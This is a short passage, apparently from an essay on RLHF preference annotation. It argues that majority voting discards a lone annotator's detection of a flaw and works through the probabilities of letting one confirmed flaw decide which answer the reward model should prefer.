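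A majority vote also discards the most useful information, that one person saw the flaw. With q at 0.2 and three independent annotators, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If annotators had to name the flaws they found, and one confirmed flaw decided the comparison, the flawed answer would win 40% of the time instead of 59%, and the reward model would again score the sound answer higher. Someone would have to check each objection, and the gain depends on annotators missing different flaws.
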